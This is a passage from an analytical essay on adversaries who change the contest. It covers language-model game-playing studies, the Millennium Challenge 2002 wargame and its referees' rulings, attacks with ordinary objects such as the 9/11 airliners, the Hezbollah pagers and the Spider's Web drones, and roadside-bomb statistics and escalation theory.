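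*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) tested how well four language models from 2024 and 2025 could apply such rules in 35 games. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the exact position after one move 96% of the time. It listed all the legal moves without mistakes in 84% of cases overall, but in only 15% in chess. After a sequence of five moves, it gave the exact position 73% of the time. This fell to 52% when the researchers replaced the names in the rules with unrelated dictionary words, which suggests the model relied partly on what the words normally mean. In a farming game whose description lacked two common-sense rules, the models behaved as if those rules were there. The study did not measure how well the models play, and stronger models have since appeared.

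A language model can also translate the rules into computer code and let a conventional search program choose the moves. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of ten games and records of five sample games of each. Four were invented for the study. In nine of the ten, the resulting program matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves itself. But the model failed to write fully correct code for gin rummy, which has complicated scoring, even after 500 calls.

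Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, had a language model write the search method as well. They developed their methods on 50 games and tested them on 19 other existing games and 360 newly generated ones. The new methods ranked above PUCT, a standard search algorithm, in 62% of the existing games and 70% of the generated ones. Specialist programs were still much better, winning nearly every game at medium and full strength. Even on their easiest settings, they held the general methods to at most 10% in Go on a small board and 7% in chess.

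A program of this kind is not tied to one list of moves, which removes part of the objection. But it still receives the new list before play begins, and the list then stays fixed until the game ends. Li and colleagues did all their development before play and left adapting the method during play as an open problem, whereas an opponent in a real conflict may change the contest partway through.

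## Millennium Challenge 2002: the red team and the referees

To rehearse against an enemy who changes the contest partway through, an army can have some of its own people play that enemy. They are called the red team, and the blue team plays the home side. The referees, or white cell, run the exercise, decide what each move achieved (adjudication), and may overrule either team. In Millennium Challenge 2002, an American exercise, the red team wrecked a blue fleet within minutes, and the referees then restored most of it.

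### Purpose, scenario and teams

Congress ordered the exercise, and Joint Forces Command ran it from July 24 to August 15, 2002. The command's job was to develop new ways for the armed services to fight together. The exercise took two years to prepare and cost $250 million. Myers (2002), in *Millennium Challenge 2002*, reports that it involved 13,500 personnel and used 42 linked computer simulations to combine real troops, ships and aircraft with simulated ones.

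The command wanted to test whether American forces could quickly defeat a determined enemy in 2007 by using an approach called rapid decisive operations. Myers, one of its analysts, explains that a traditional campaign mainly wears down the enemy's forces, while the new kind would target enemy leaders' will and ability to resist, using diplomacy, money and information as well as weapons. Planners would rely on an operational net assessment, which pooled intelligence from many agencies and linked each possible action to its likely effects on the enemy, so the approach depended heavily on predicting what the enemy would do.

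The scenario was set in 2007. Country Red lies along a strait that carries much of the world's oil. A renegade general has seized islands in the strait from a neighboring state, interrupted oil shipments, and threatened nearby countries with chemical and biological weapons. *Fleet Battle Experiment Juliet Final Reconstruction and Analysis Report* (Gallup, Schacher and Jensen, 2003) describes this setting in its account of the Navy's own experiment within Millennium Challenge. Military ranges in the American Southwest stood in for Country Red, and waters off Southern California for the strait.

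Lieutenant General B. B. Bell led the blue team of 350 people, who had to reopen the shipping lanes, eliminate the weapons, and make Red's rulers give up their regional ambitions. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, led a red team of 90, who had to keep the regime in power and reduce blue's presence in the region. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015), which is based on interviews with most of the senior officials, reports that General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, personally chose Van Riper, partly because he considered him a "devious sort of guy." Gary Luck, a retired Army general, led the white cell.

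### The promise of free play

Van Riper had reason to distrust the referees. In an exercise the year before, Unified Vision 2001, he had played the leader of a landlocked regional power. According to Zenko, the referees told him at a crucial point that blue had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried ballistic missiles, although blue's commander had never known where they were. The referees had assumed that future American sensors would find the missiles. Joint Forces Command then told Congress that the exercise had corroborated its ideas.

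When Van Riper complained, the command promised him that the next exercise would be honest and allow free play, meaning each side could choose its own moves. Just before the exercise began, Kernan repeated publicly that it was free play and that the opposing force could win.

### The strike of July 27

Blue began with diplomacy. On July 23 it sent Country Red a note warning that American forces would use all necessary means to stop a list of actions by the renegade general. A declaration dated July 25 made eight demands, the last being surrender, and set a deadline of 10 a.m. Eastern time on July 27.

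Van Riper (2002), in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, a secret memo dated August 12, explains how this looked from red's side. The United States had recently announced a policy of preemption, or attacking threats before they could strike, so the deadline seemed to mark the start of an American attack. Red had twice tried and failed to open talks, and early on July 27 a second group of blue amphibious ships came through the strait. Van Riper concluded that his best chance was to strike first. The ultimatum was supposed to make red give way, but red could also infer from it roughly when the attack would come.

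Red's preparations gave blue little to overhear. Van Riper assumed that blue could intercept radio, cell phones and satellite calls, so couriers carried the most sensitive messages. Control towers signaled to departing aircraft with flashing lights. Subordinates had broad orders and knew their commander well, so they could act without asking him. On July 26, about two thirds of the aircraft in the plan flew a rehearsal over land, and blue did not react.

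Once the fleet was within range, red fired missiles at it from launchers on land, from commercial ships, and from aircraft flying low without using their radios. Speedboats full of explosives attacked at the same time. The Aegis system, which tracks incoming missiles and tries to shoot them down, could not keep up with so many targets. Bell later said red had "sunk my damn navy." Van Riper told Zenko it was all over in five or ten minutes.

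This move was new to blue's planners, but not to everyone on blue's side. A mid-July intelligence assessment had reported that red seemed to be training to hit an important American ship with missiles from the surface and the air at nearly the same moment. Major General Dean Cash, who had designed the experiment, discussed the strike at a Pentagon briefing on September 17, published as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said that the controllers and blue's commander saw it coming, but the commander's staff did not. The commander was talking almost constantly with other commanders and had a feeling that his staff's advice was wrong.

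Red's methods of communication were also in the assessment's database. Blue still expected that destroying the main communication links would make red switch to phones that blue could intercept. Like the French before the Ardennes attack of 1940, blue had more information than it used. An organization can know about a possible move even if its defense planners don't take it into account.

### How many ships red sank

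Zenko puts blue's losses at 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, several cruisers and five amphibious ships. Popular accounts often give 16. An article from Inside the Pentagon, excerpted by OODA Loop, uses that number for the fleet Van Riper decided to attack, which is not necessarily the number he sank.

The memo describes two further counts of the ships lost. A retired naval officer with 30 years in surface warfare assessed the damage each simulated hit would have done. He found heavy losses, including four amphibious ships. The white cell ruled that red had destroyed only four ships, none of them amphibious ships or major warships. Van Riper called this figure "re-engineered" because the referees had worked backward from the ships that blue needed to continue.

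The naval officer also revised his own count. A fault in how the simulations fitted together had kept blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. When he removed every hit by such a missile, the total fell by only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*. That fault alone therefore does not explain the disaster, though it was not the only one that favored red.

Gallup and colleagues' timeline agrees better with the referees. It shows the carrier group and the amphibious group as "hit" on July 27 and lists individual sinkings, including three destroyers, at several points in the exercise. Nobody can say how many ships a real attack of this kind would have sunk, because the figure of 19 comes from a flawed simulation and the figure of four from referees who needed a fleet.

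Retellings also tend to exaggerate the role of the small boats. In the memo, Van Riper wrote that red's small boats, fishing fleet, pirates, mini-submarines and captured freighters had "minimal effects" in the exercise. A reporter at the September briefing said that Van Riper blamed most of the naval losses on cruise missiles, and Kernan said this was possible. When the National Security Archive (2024), a research group, announced the memo's release, it highlighted a warning that the American military was vulnerable to "low-tech warfare." Red's signaling was low-tech, but the couriers and lights mattered because they helped conceal a large and fairly conventional missile attack.

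### What the referees changed

Luck phoned Kernan to tell him the fleet had been sunk. Paratroopers and marines were waiting at bases across the country to practice a landing that needed the fleet's support, so Kernan told the white cell to refloat the ships. Zenko reports that the blue team learned from the first attack and fought off later ones.

The refloating is the best-known part of the story, but most of Van Riper's memo concerns other restrictions, some of which were in place before the strike. From the start, red could not begin any significant attack between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. unless it was responding to a blue action. The referees said blue had too few people to staff a night shift.

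They rewrote this rule on July 28, forbidding red's ships to move at night, and again on July 29, when they let both sides move. Under the last version, on land "Red forces will not initiate combat but Blue may." Zenko writes that neither side could attack at night, which does not fit this wording. Van Riper counted three changes in three days, but the memo documents an original rule and two revisions. He thought the night ban itself did significant damage to the test and the changes to it did little.

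The memo also lists rulings on particular moves, along with the reasons the referees gave.

| Date | Ruling | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Before play began | Red may not lay mines, or fire on blue from merchant ships, while blue's forces sail into the Gulf | Blue could not revise its orders during that period |
| July 27 | Terrorists allied with red may not shoot down an airliner in blue's service | The computer handling blue's deployment could not stop or change its run |
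| July 29 | The exercise director starts to direct red's forces | Blue had not prepared the way for its landings |
| July 29 | Red may not use nerve gas | It did not suit the general whom Van Riper was playing |
| August 1 | Red may not use chemical weapons | Blue's response would require a higher security classification |
| August 5 | Red's troops surrender on two of the four disputed islands | Blue could not gather enough force to attack all four |
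| August 5 to 9 | Referees set the red commander's location each day until his planned death | Blue could not find him |

Most of these reasons concern schedules, staffing and computers. Only the reason for refusing nerve gas on July 29 is a judgment about how such an enemy would behave. The August 5 rulings went beyond blocking red's actions and gave blue successes it had not been able to achieve in play.

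The change on July 29 did the most harm to the test. The exercise director began sending instructions to Van Riper's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. Red received orders that day to switch on its air defense radars and absorb the blue strikes that would follow. If any radars survived and threatened the landing, the controllers would turn them off. Zenko adds that the white cell forbade red to fire on blue's troop transports, including the V-22 Osprey, which Van Riper had expected to find easily on radar.

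Van Riper told his team to follow the chief of staff's orders, gave up command six days into the exercise, and stayed on as an adviser. From then on, he wrote, blue no longer faced a "thinking and adaptive" enemy. Sean Naylor reported Van Riper's complaint in the Army Times on August 16, the day after the exercise ended. The headline, which Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008) reproduces, quoted him calling the exercise "almost entirely scripted."

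### Expectations and written rules

The referees reversed much of what red did, but Kernan did not cite a rule against red's strike. Zenko reports that when Van Riper complained to Kernan, Kernan told him he was "playing out of character" and that the real enemy would never have done what he did.

No account of the exercise identifies a written rule that the strike broke. The memo describes two rules that might have applied, the night ban and a limit on when red could launch ballistic missiles. Kernan and Cash answered questions about Van Riper at length in September and accused him of breaking neither. Before play began, red also had to get its weapons and equipment approved and justify each request in detail. The controllers watched the strike develop and could have stopped it, but they let it happen. Bell thought Van Riper had done exactly what a red team is supposed to do.

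Van Riper came closest to breaking the rules in how he played his character, a renegade general. Cash said that his staff had worked hard on the general's personality, and that some of what Van Riper wanted to do made no sense for that character. Van Riper wrote that his description of the general came from the command's experimentation directorate, which Cash headed, and that it clearly included a willingness to use chemical weapons if blue invaded the mainland. The two men may have been working from different descriptions, or reading the same one differently. Their dispute was more about chemical weapons, which red never used, than about the missile attack.

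The red team therefore did things blue did not expect, but no one has shown that it broke the rules of the exercise. The referees changed the rules more often than red did. *IX. How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006), an essay that accepts many of the command's explanations, has no answer to Van Riper's charge that the organizers would not accept an enemy who acted in ways a Western army would not.

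### The organizers' case

Kernan's main defense was that Millennium Challenge was an experiment, but Van Riper had treated it as an exercise. He explained that troops in an exercise practice known methods against known standards, while an experiment tests an idea, and the organizers may have to arrange conditions for the test to take place.

This distinction predated the complaint. Garamone (2002) had already called Millennium Challenge an experiment in *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories*, a Defense Department article published before play began. But Kernan had also promised free play, and in September he said he wished he hadn't used the phrase.

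The use of live forces limited the organizers' options. The C-17 transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours, because the military needed them for operations in Afghanistan and for protecting American airspace. If red had contaminated the landing area with nerve gas, Kernan said, a real commander would have waited or landed elsewhere. The organizers could do neither, since they had no spare days and only certain training areas. General Peter Pace, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made a similar case for refloating the ships, arguing that a fleet that would otherwise sit idle could provide almost two more weeks of results.

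This is a good reason to restart after a disaster, but it does not justify counting the later events as evidence that blue's methods worked. The referees could have recorded the fleet as lost, announced a second trial, and let red plan freely again. Once they began choosing red's moves, blue's success showed mainly that its forces could carry out a landing the enemy had been ordered not to disrupt.

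Kernan also argued that the simulation had favored red. Real amphibious ships were taking part and had to stay in narrow lanes near the coast to avoid commercial traffic. The computer moved the simulated fleet to match them. Warships that would normally have stayed beyond the horizon were suddenly visible from shore, and red attacked at about that time.

The fleet's defenses were also a problem because their software came from a model of war on the open ocean. When switched on, it attacked simulated airliners and merchant ships, so the operators had to turn part of it off. Gallup and colleagues add that the people operating the ships in the simulation could lose them through poor handling, however good blue's plans were.

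Because of these faults, red probably sank more ships than a real attack would have. But a fleet that has to reopen a strait must eventually enter coastal waters, and Gallup and colleagues themselves describe access to those waters as something the Navy would have to provide. When a reporter asked Cash whether the exercise was supposed to test fighting there, he said he did not think so, but conceded that the staff should have anticipated the attack and done something about it.

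Other faults helped blue. It had weapons that the Pentagon did not expect to field until well after 2007, including an airborne laser. By Van Riper's count, blue fired 67 more interceptor missiles than it could have owned. Gallup and colleagues mention the use of Harpoons, which are expensive anti-ship missiles, against small motor whaleboats, with no accounting for their cost or replacement time. Adding up the faults on each side doesn't give a corrected result, because nobody reran the battle without them.

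### What the command admitted

Senior officers, including Pace, publicly denied that the exercise was rigged. Kernan said in September that the organizers had not preconceived anything. Zenko writes that officials also claimed that all 11 major concepts had passed.

Kernan was more cautious at the September briefing. He said that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward. Effects-based operations, the method of aiming at an enemy's will and decisions, needed refinement, and so did the operational net assessment. Cash said that the assessment was supposed to let blue "see all, know all" and had obviously failed. Red's attack had tested the assessment more directly than the other concepts, and the organizers were right to conclude that it needed refinement.

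U.S. Joint Forces Command's 752-page final report went unpublished for years. In the opening summary, the command called the experiment its most extensive and realistic assessment of these concepts so far. Later in the report, in a passage Zenko quotes, it acknowledged that red's free play was "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted" and that this scripting had "ensured a blue team operational victory." It also conceded that the rule changes had caused confusion and might have given blue an advantage.

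This admission supports Van Riper's central complaint, but it does not show that the organizers had planned a blue victory from the beginning. If they had, they probably would not have appointed a commander known for deviousness and then watched him prepare his attack. Van Riper himself said the outcome was fixed by July 31, a week into the exercise. More likely, the organizers wanted an open contest but also needed a landing on a particular day, and they gave up the open contest when they could no longer have both.

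The plan for analyzing the experiment made an unfavorable verdict harder to reach, because it defined success as validating, refining, modifying or revising the idea of rapid decisive operations and did not mention abandoning it. Cash nevertheless said in September that he wanted bad concepts to fail, and that some had.

### What one exercise can show

Millennium Challenge was run only once. Gallup and colleagues complained that nearly complete free play had made it impossible to reset conditions and try again. This is compatible with Van Riper's complaint that red was constrained, because they were studying how the Navy's staff planned its operations, and a staff could have a fairly free hand while the referees controlled its enemy. Without repetition, nobody can tell how often red's attack would have worked, or how much its success depended on the ships being so near the shore.

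The staff's surprise is better evidence than the sinking of the ships. The misplaced ships and disabled defenses affected what happened after red fired, but they don't explain why the staff, with reports of red's training in its own files, failed to expect an attack at all. Cash partly excused the staff because the experiment had forced it to use unfamiliar tools while keeping its old planning methods. But the players' surprise was genuine, and it impressed Bell enough that he later set up at least 20 red teams in his commands in Europe and Korea.

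The exercise is much weaker evidence about who wins when an enemy may do anything. Red's first attack succeeded, but blue then got its ships back and red had to follow orders that restricted what it could do. The exercise is also weak evidence that intelligence matters little in open conflict, because red did well through an experienced commander's judgment of what blue could intercept, what blue would expect, and when blue would attack.

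Even before the referees stepped in, red's action space was only partly open. Red could surprise blue's staff, but the simulation could process a missile strike on a ship only if it already contained the missile, the launcher and the ship. Van Riper wrote that the model left out blue's roads, power plants and other infrastructure, so referees had to judge attacks on them by hand and in less detail. Red could find a new use for something already in the model, such as firing missiles from a merchant ship, more easily than it could add something new, whereas insurgents can make weapons out of household goods without anyone's approval.

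Several of red's attempts to change the contest had almost no effect because the referees did not work out their consequences. Red wanted to escalate with chemical weapons but could not. It tried to widen the conflict through terrorist groups, which carried out 13 successful attacks in the surrounding region, but it saw no sign that blue had noticed. It also tried to keep blue unsure whether the renegade general was acting against his own government. The referees restricted this for the first two days because the American officials who would have had to respond were busy with their real jobs.

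Diplomacy could not end the war either. Van Riper accepted that the organizers could not let negotiations succeed, since that would have canceled the landing, but he thought blue should at least have pretended to negotiate. When the fighting stopped, red still controlled its southern mainland. Zenko judges that the regime had partly survived, though much weakened. In a real war, a government that mainly wanted to stay in power might have called that a victory, but the exercise could not test whether anyone would have believed it.

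## Ordinary objects used as weapons

Unlike the red team in Millennium Challenge, attackers in a real conflict don't need their weapons approved. Since 2001, several have done great damage with things the defender was used to, such as airliners, pagers and trucks.

### Why defenders overlook ordinary objects

Guards cannot inspect everything, so they check objects that seem threatening and let ordinary ones pass. Suppose 1,000 trucks drive past an air base every day and a thorough search takes 20 minutes. Searching them all would occupy about 42 guards for a full eight-hour shift. If one truck in a million is hostile, those guards would work for nearly three years, on average, before they found one. Letting the trucks pass is sensible on almost every day, but an attack can succeed with a single hostile truck that goes unsearched.

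An ordinary object can get close to a target that a tank or a gunman could not reach, and people trust it enough to carry it in a pocket or park next to it. Ordinary objects are also common, which helps an attacker in two ways. One hostile truck is hard to pick out among thousands of harmless ones, and an attacker who controls thousands of identical objects can use them all at once.

An attacker who uses ordinary objects as weapons has to take control of them without anyone noticing and keep the secret until the attack, which gets harder as more people and objects are involved. An object that goes everywhere also tends to hurt bystanders. After the first attack, the defender can treat the object as a threat, although that is difficult when a whole society depends on it.

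This kind of surprise is tactical. It catches the defender unprepared and does damage, but it does not necessarily get the attacker what they were fighting for.

### The airliners of September 11, 2001

On September 11, 2001, 19 members of al-Qaeda hijacked four American airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania. Nearly 3,000 people died. Air & Space Forces Magazine recounts that the hijackers got past every layer of American civil aviation security at the time.

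*Foresight—and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's final report, explains the attacks in terms of failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. The famous phrase "failure of imagination" is a little misleading, because the chapter also shows that several officials had imagined something very similar. In 1995, a man involved in a plot against airliners told the Philippine authorities that he and an accomplice had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. In August 1998, American intelligence heard that a Libyan group wanted to fly an aircraft into the World Trade Center, though nobody could corroborate it. That year Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, ran a paper exercise in which terrorists loaded a stolen business jet with explosives and flew it toward Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters, but the president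 would have to set the rules for using them, and there was no procedure for asking him to.

Analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration came closest to anticipating the September 11 attacks. In August 1999 they listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among the things al-Qaeda might do, but judged it unlikely because it would leave no opportunity to bargain for the release of prisoners. The analysts had considered the move and given it a low probability, so they were not unaware of it in the game theorists' sense. They were wrong about what the hijackers would want. Planners at NORAD, the command that defends North American airspace, also considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas would hit the Pentagon. They dropped the idea because they thought it was too unrealistic and would distract too much from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea.

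Clarke argued in his defense, reasonably, that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one speculation among tens or even hundreds of thousands of reported threats. The commission was also wary of hindsight, but it noted that American intelligence had spent decades developing a way to sort such warnings. Analysts were supposed to think through how an enemy might attack, identify the signs its preparations would produce, collect information on those signs, and arrange defenses against the worst possibilities. The commission found that these methods "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried" against al-Qaeda, except on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

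The commission believed that if the CIA's counterterrorism center had tried these methods, it would soon have noticed that the plan depended on finding someone willing to die and able to fly a large jet. Flight training would then have been a sign to watch for. In July 2001 an FBI report raised the possibility that terrorists were taking aircraft training in Arizona, and in August the authorities arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had behaved suspiciously at a Minnesota flight school. The CIA's leaders received a briefing on him headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly." The commission found that the news had no effect on warning, because the system was not set up to recognize what it might mean.

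Al-Qaeda had already used truck bombs, and in 2000 it attacked the destroyer USS *Cole* with a boat full of explosives, much as red's speedboats later attacked the fleet in Millennium Challenge. The 9/11 Commission thought it was not a large step from trucks and boats to planes. An attack like September 11 was therefore foreseeable, but that does not mean anyone could have prevented it. Clarke admitted that the attack would still have happened even if the government had immediately adopted all his policy advice in 2001.

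The trick began to fail within hours, when passengers on the fourth plane learned by phone about the crashes in New York, understood that their hijackers did not intend to land, and fought back. Until that morning, it had been reasonable to advise passengers to sit still during a hijacking. Airlines later fitted stronger cockpit doors, one of the changes the commission says a serious study of suicide hijacking could have suggested beforehand.

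The attack started the war that al-Qaeda's hosts, the Taliban, had most to fear. American officials had previously regarded a full invasion of Afghanistan as practically inconceivable, but within weeks the United States was fighting there. Al-Qaeda lost its sanctuary, and the United States spent 20 years in a war that ended with the Taliban back in power. The nineteen hijackers had an enormous effect on world politics, but that doesn't mean their leaders got the result they wanted.

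### The pagers in Lebanon, September 2024

At about 3:30 p.m. on September 17, 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia and political party, exploded almost simultaneously. Hundreds of walkie-talkies exploded the next day. *Israel Has Booby-Trapped the Pagers of Hezbollah Members, Killing or Injuring Thousands* (Hage Ali, 2024) reports 12 dead and nearly 3,000 injured on the first day. *One year after deadly pager blasts, Hezbollah is still reeling* (The New Arab, 2025) reports at least 42 dead and more than 3,500 wounded over both days. The victims included two children and medical staff at Hezbollah's civilian institutions.

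Hezbollah was actively looking for sabotage before its pagers exploded in 2024, but it trusted its tests too much. Dawn's *Hezbollah handed out pagers hours before blasts, even after checks* (2024), a Reuters report, describes a continuing sweep of the group's electronic equipment. One member received a new pager the day before it blew up. Naim Qassem, who has led Hezbollah since Israel killed his predecessor, discussed the failure on television the following summer. According to The New Arab's *What Hezbollah's chief Naim Qassem revealed about the deadly pager bombings* (2025), he said that the first tests had found nothing and that Israel had infiltrated the whole supply chain. L'Orient Today reported that he also blamed "negligence or oversight" during the purchase. Qassem had an obvious interest in describing the sabotage as impossible to detect, but the sweep supports part of his account.

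Hezbollah may also have been close to discovering that the pagers were rigged. In the same interview, covered in The Algemeiner's *Hezbollah Chief Admits Underestimating Israel's Surveillance Ahead of Pager Attack* (2025), Qassem said that anomalies had made members suspicious in the last few days before the attack. Some tried to break a pager open, and he suggested that this led Israel to detonate the devices earlier than planned. Soon after the attack, a writer in New Lines Magazine had argued that Israel must have been able to detonate the pagers only for a limited time, and struck because it could not risk losing the chance. If so, the need for secrecy helped determine when this part of the war started.

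Explosive pagers were much easier to detect after the attack. Qassem said that Turkish intelligence seized another 1,500 of them at Istanbul airport following a warning from Lebanon. Hezbollah also changed how it communicated. In NPR's *A Hezbollah commander describes battling Israel in Lebanon* (2026), a field commander said that the group no longer imported any electronics. It used old radios, sent some orders by motorcycle courier, and divided its fighters into units that did not talk to each other. These precautions have drawbacks, since a note sent by motorcycle is slower than a radio call, and a fighter who knows only his own task can't easily help with someone else's. Israel can therefore still benefit from the attack even if it never sabotages another device.

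Analysts disagreed from the start about how much the pager attack would achieve. USIP's *Israeli Cyberattacks Cripple Hezbollah* called it the largest single blow the militia had suffered. The Israeli site Ynetnews' *Pager blasts expose Hezbollah's vulnerability, but change remains unlikely* said it hurt morale but would not let the residents of northern Israel go home. In the weeks that followed, Israel killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, and many senior commanders. A ceasefire in November required the group to give up its weapons. The pager attack and a large bombing campaign probably both contributed to that outcome, but nobody can say how much each mattered.

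The outcome did not last. A commander quoted by NPR claimed that Hezbollah had let the Lebanese army confiscate "empty boxes" and old stock while the group rearmed. He had reason to exaggerate, but Hezbollah did start firing rockets into Israel again on March 2, 2026, and went on to fire thousands. In an agreement that June, Israel tied its withdrawal from Lebanon to Hezbollah's disarmament (Cornwell and Gebeily, 2026, *UK, Italy among states considered to verify Hezbollah disarmament, sources say*). In November 2026, the American ambassador was still pressing the group to disarm voluntarily, Arab News reported.

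In this case the stronger side used surprise, although people often associate improvised surprise with the weaker side. A capable intelligence service spent about a decade preparing, and having more money, time and skill made the unlisted move easier to carry out.

### The drones at Russian air bases, June 2025

On June 1, 2025, in an operation it named Spider's Web, Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with small drones launched from trucks that had driven close to the bases. One of the bases, Belaya, is in the Irkutsk region of Siberia. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Zelensky hails Ukraine's 'brilliant operation' to destroy over 40 Russian military aircraft* (2025), the operation used 117 drones and, by Ukraine's estimate, did $7 billion of damage.

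Estimates of the losses vary by a factor of about four, partly because some count aircraft hit and others count aircraft destroyed. President Zelensky said more than 40 were destroyed. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU releases unique footage of special operation 'Spider Web'* reports 41 hit at four bases, most of them beyond repair. A senior NATO official, whom Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) cites via the news outlet Meduza, accepted that about 40 were damaged but thought only 10 to 13 were destroyed. In Reuters' *Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025), two American officials estimated that up to 20 were hit and around 10 destroyed. The two outside estimates roughly agree on the number destroyed, so that figure is safer to use. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* notes that no satellite image or video shows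 a destroyed Tu-160, the more modern of Russia's two heavy bombers, although Ukraine claimed to have attacked some.

Russia has not published an inquiry like the American one, so what its commanders expected is partly guesswork. They certainly knew about drones. Satellite photographs described by CBS News (2025) show unusual objects on top of some of the undamaged aircraft, possibly an attempt to protect them. Yet TWZ's *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault* points out that several bombers were in the open, loaded with cruise missiles. The most likely explanation is that the Russians had thought about drones coming from Ukraine and relied on distance to stop them, but a truck on a Siberian road could bring the drones close. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said that Americans might well look at the attack and wonder what they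 would do in Russia's place, so Russia was probably not the only country unprepared for one like it.

*More Russian Tu-95s sit idle than Ukraine destroyed* (Zoria, 2026) reports that open-source analysts counted 24 of Russia's 55 Tu-95 bombers as still active by the end of November 2026, 22 of them some 6,000 kilometers from Ukraine. The distance makes every mission longer and wears out old aircraft. Moving the bombers is only a partial answer to the truck attack, because distance does little to stop another truck.

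The same count suggests that Spider's Web shouldn't get too much credit. Of the 31 missing bombers in NV's *Russia lost half its Tu-95 fleet since 2022* (2026), more were sitting idle, some without propellers, than Ukraine had destroyed in the whole war, although the headline suggests battle losses. Ukraine did permanent damage to a force that had fired thousands of missiles at it, because the Tu-95 is out of production and Russia can't replace the bombers it has lost. But Russia has kept firing missiles from those that remain. Axe's *Russia just accidentally crashed its first Tu-95 bomber in 11 years* (2026) reports that a raid on September 8, 2026 needed only six bombers.

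### Roadside bombs and declining returns

Measuring how fast an attack's effect wears off requires repeated attacks. Insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan planted tens of thousands of homemade roadside bombs, and the Pentagon kept count. JIEDDO's *Annual Report FY 2008* (2008), from the American agency set up to defeat these bombs, says that in June 2003 each bomb caused, on average, more than one casualty among coalition troops. By the end of 2008, insurgents had to plant more than nine bombs to cause one casualty.

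Countermeasures were partly responsible for that improvement. The agency's figures for Iraq allow a rough calculation of how much of it came from weaker bombs and how much from fewer bombs. In the figures below, September 2006 is set at 100.

| Iraq, September | Bomb incidents | Coalition casualties from bombs | Casualties per incident, compared with 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
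| 2007 | 67 | 56 | 0.84 |
| 2008 | 22 | 9 | 0.41 |

If each incident had caused as many casualties as in 2006, the total would still have fallen by 78%, because there were far fewer incidents. Casualties fell by 91% because the average incident also caused fewer of them. JIEDDO credited the drop in bombings partly to its own work, but also to extra American troops, better Iraqi forces, a ceasefire by the Shiite leader Muqtada al-Sadr, and the Sons of Iraq, Sunni groups that had turned against al-Qaeda. Lieutenant General Thomas Metz, the agency's director, said these groups were especially helpful in reporting where bombs lay, according to DVIDS, the American military's news service. Equipment mattered, but many people who might have planted bombs, or kept quiet about them, had also changed their minds about the war.

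Until early 2008, insurgents in Afghanistan mostly attacked with guns, rockets and mortars, but by August of that year bombs accounted for about three quarters of their attacks. Barbero told the Senate in *Statement By Lieutenant General Michael D. Barbero* (2012) that bomb incidents rose from 9,300 in 2009 to 16,800 in 2011, and that there were nearly 14,500 in 2012 by mid-December.

The average bomb did become less dangerous. Pellerin's *Effective Bomb Attacks Decline in Afghanistan* (2011) reports that the share of effective attacks fell from 25% to 16% between August 2010 and January 2011, as the Americans added surveillance balloons and many more units to clear the roads. Insurgents were still planting 1,300 to 1,500 bombs a month. At 1,400 a month, effective attacks would have fallen from 350 to 224, which is still about seven a day. Casualties were meanwhile rising in the south. The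 Associated Press's *US troops score win against IEDs in Afghanistan* later reported a share of 5% for early 2012, down from between 10% and 12% a year before. That earlier range does not match the 16% for January 2011, perhaps because officials counted differently. CSIS's *Afghan and Iraqi Metrics and the IED Threat* (2010) had warned that the same raw data could be presented in many ways.

Common Dreams' *How the US Quietly Lost the IED War in Afghanistan* (2012) uses the agency's own records to dispute the official optimism. Commanders wanted more patrols on foot, partly to win over the population, but troops were easier to hurt outside their armored vehicles. Bomb attacks that caused casualties on those patrols rose from 21 in October 2009 to an average of 40 a month between March and December 2010. The patrols also failed to gain residents' trust, and the share of bombs that residents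 turned in fell from 3% to below 1%.

The number of foreign troops killed by bombs eventually fell, from 368 in 2010 to 252 in 2011, although the Americans had begun to withdraw by then. Stars and Stripes (2012) put the cost of lowering the bombs' success rate at $45 billion for armored vehicles and more than $20 billion in other spending. The average bomb achieved much less than before, but the insurgents' materials were so cheap that planting another was still worthwhile even if most failed.

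## Escalating out of a losing contest

A side that is losing a contest can keep at it, as insurgents in Afghanistan did when their roadside bombs became less effective. It can also make the conflict more violent or spread it. RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study for the US Air Force, defines escalation as an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Firing twice as many shells along the same front might not count, but firing a single shell at the enemy's capital probably would.

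### Kahn's ladder and the ways off it

Vertical escalation is the turn to more violent methods. In *On Escalation* (1965), the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described it as a ladder with 44 rungs. At the bottom is an "ostensible crisis," in which governments hint, not quite sincerely, that a dispute could turn serious. Nuclear weapons first go off at rung 15, and at the top both sides fire everything they have without any plan. Kahn wanted to show that governments could stop at many points between a crisis and total destruction, and that they could climb down as well as up.

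He also described *escalation dominance*, the advantage of the side that would do better on the higher rungs. A losing side gains nothing by escalating if it would lose there too, unless the stronger side is unwilling to follow.

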